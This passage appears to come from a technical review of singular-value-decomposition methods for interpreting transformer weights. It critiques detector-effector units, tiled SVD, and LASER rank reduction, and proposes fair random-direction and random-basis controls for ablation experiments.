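Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak extend the search for causal directions to MLPs in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026. In each of what they call detector-effector units, one singular vector detects an input pattern, and the strength of the match scales a second vector, the effector, which carries the meaning of the output. Their Subspace Contribution Analysis measures how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction.

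For the output matrix W_out, the calculation is exact:

W_out f(z) = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢᵀf(z))uᵢ

where z is the vector of neuron inputs. But these detectors read the neurons' outputs, after the nonlinearity f. To find out what a direction of the input matrix W_in contributes, we have to go through f, and the answer depends on the rule we choose.

In the earlier ReLU example, the first neuron receives −3 from one singular direction and 6 from the other, and outputs 3. Removing the first contribution raises the output to 6, so its effect, the original output minus the new one, is −3. Removing the second lowers the output to 0, so its effect is +3. The two effects add up to 0, although the neuron outputs 3. We can instead add the contributions in both possible orders and average each one's effect on the output. This gives −1.5 and 4.5, which do add up to 3. Neither rule is wrong, but an input direction's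 "contribution" means little unless we know which rule was used to calculate it.

The paper reports that its method is orders of magnitude faster on the GPT-2 family than interpretability methods that train a proxy model. This is plausible, since an SVD needs no training. The paper also claims greater fidelity to the weights. This advantage is real but not specific to singular vectors, since any orthonormal basis reproduces the weights exactly. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that dense pretrained transformers don't naturally provide interpretable units.

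Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, question whether it is best to decompose the whole matrix. They split the columns of each matrix in Gemma-2-2B into blocks, usually of 512, and take the top two singular directions of each block. They measure the average share of the matrix's output that lies along each write direction, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the average was 0.122 for the block directions and 0.015 for an equal number of whole-matrix directions.

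This comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix directions. With 9,216 columns, there are 18 blocks and 36 directions. The shares of the output's squared length along 36 orthogonal directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.028. Directions from different blocks needn't be orthogonal, and their average can reach 0.122 only because many of them overlap. Using 36 copies of one good direction would give an even higher average. Adding up the shares for the 36 singular directions of the whole matrix gives about 54% of the output's squared length, which is respectable.

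### Rank reduction and LASER

Removing singular directions can also improve a model's answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced single weight matrices with low-rank approximations, a method they call LASER. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, applying LASER to one layer of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. The gains came mostly from late MLP layers, while the same reduction in early MLP layers made the model worse.

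The questions that benefited tended to be about facts that are rare in the training data. Before the reduction, the model often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the directions with small singular values, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type. They concluded that these directions add noise that hides weakly learned facts.

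"Noise" may be the wrong word for the removed directions, because they were of some use on ordinary text. Removing them raised perplexity on GPT-J's own training data from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a different explanation, in which MLP layers learn which words commonly go together and attention layers find the answer in the context. On this account, weakening a late MLP helps on these questions because it moves the model from a common word, which is often a good prediction elsewhere, to the right one.

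Later work continued to treat small singular values as dispensable. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to tensors and describes the discarded components as less important or noisy. In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), which uses rank reduction when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics, keeping the largest singular directions worked better than keeping the smallest, a random selection or a mixture of large and small ones. However, *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) removed the singular values that looked random from a small image classifier, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. Staats and colleagues also found small singular values that matter in the removal experiments described earlier.

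LASER shows that a large group of directions affects an answer, but it shows very little about any one of them because it removes so many at once. For many datasets the best setting keeps less than a fifth of a matrix's rank, which means removing over 3,000 directions in a 4096-dimensional model.

### From an effect to a unit of computation

If removing one singular direction changes the model's answer, and mean or counterfactual ablation of that direction also changes it, then the model depends on what the matrix writes along that direction on these prompts. To call the direction a unit of computation, we would also have to show that it has only one function, that it performs all of that function, and that a different choice of axes would not describe the matrix better.

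A pair of singular directions that is rotated relative to the model's features can pass the removal test without meeting these conditions. Suppose that W has singular values 10 and 9, and that the model stores gender along a = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. The output for a is 7.07u₁ + 6.36u₂. If later layers read the output along (u₁ + u₂)/√2, they receive 9.5. Removing the first singular direction leaves 4.5, and removing the second leaves 5. Both directions look important, so we might report two gender units even though the model has one gender feature.

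We can detect this by removing other directions in the same plane. Subtracting Waaᵀ from W removes the whole signal, but if we use (v₁ − v₂)/√2 instead of a, the edit changes nothing. Whenever two singular directions of a matrix affect the same answer, it is worth trying a few rotations of them within their plane before labeling either one. *Decomposing Representation Space* (2025) looks for whole subspaces in GPT-2 small's hidden states and uses interventions to check whether they match the variables in known circuits.

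Later layers can hide an effect or create one. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that take over when the main name movers fail. If removing a direction directly lowers the correct name's logit by 2 and the backup heads restore 1.5, the total effect is a drop of only 0.5, which understates how much the direction contributed before it was removed. We therefore need to measure both the direct and total effects. The swap between "he" and "she" measures only the direct effect.

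Manvi and Tajreen added write directions from their blocks to Gemma's residual stream and compared the change in the logits with the change predicted from the direct path through W_U alone. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer but between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, so the direct path was almost useless for predicting the effect of an early direction.

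A mask fitted to one task can't show what a direction does on other text. The direction that favours feminine words on every pronoun prompt gets a mask near zero because the task compares "he" with "she". If the corrupted prompts replaced the person with an object, the same direction might be essential. Ahmad and colleagues find that the top direction of head 9.6 picks out the first token in several tasks, which makes it the best candidate for a reusable unit in their paper. But the first token's hidden state is unusual on any text, so many directions might pick it out.

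These studies also have not compared a singular direction with random directions that contribute as much to the head's output. Removing a larger part of a head's output will usually have a larger effect, whatever that part represents. The "fire" and attention-tracing experiments lacked this control too.

A fair control is easy to construct. Let y be the output of a head, with length 10, and suppose that one singular direction contributes a vector of length 6. Choose a random unit vector w that is orthogonal to y and lies in the subspace to which the head writes, and let

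r = 0.6(y/10) + 0.8w

The component of y along r is also 6, so removing it leaves an output of length 8, as removing the singular contribution does. If the singular direction changes the answer much more than most such vectors r, its effect doesn't come from size alone. If we picked that direction because it had the largest effect out of 64, we should compare it with the largest effect among 64 random ones.

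The masks need the random-basis test from the section on attention scores, with the same objective and penalty. If two prompts differ along one singular direction, that difference would spread over many directions in a random basis. If masks in a random basis also needed only about 9% of the directions to reach a divergence of 0.21 on the indirect-object task, that small percentage would reflect how little of the model the task requires.
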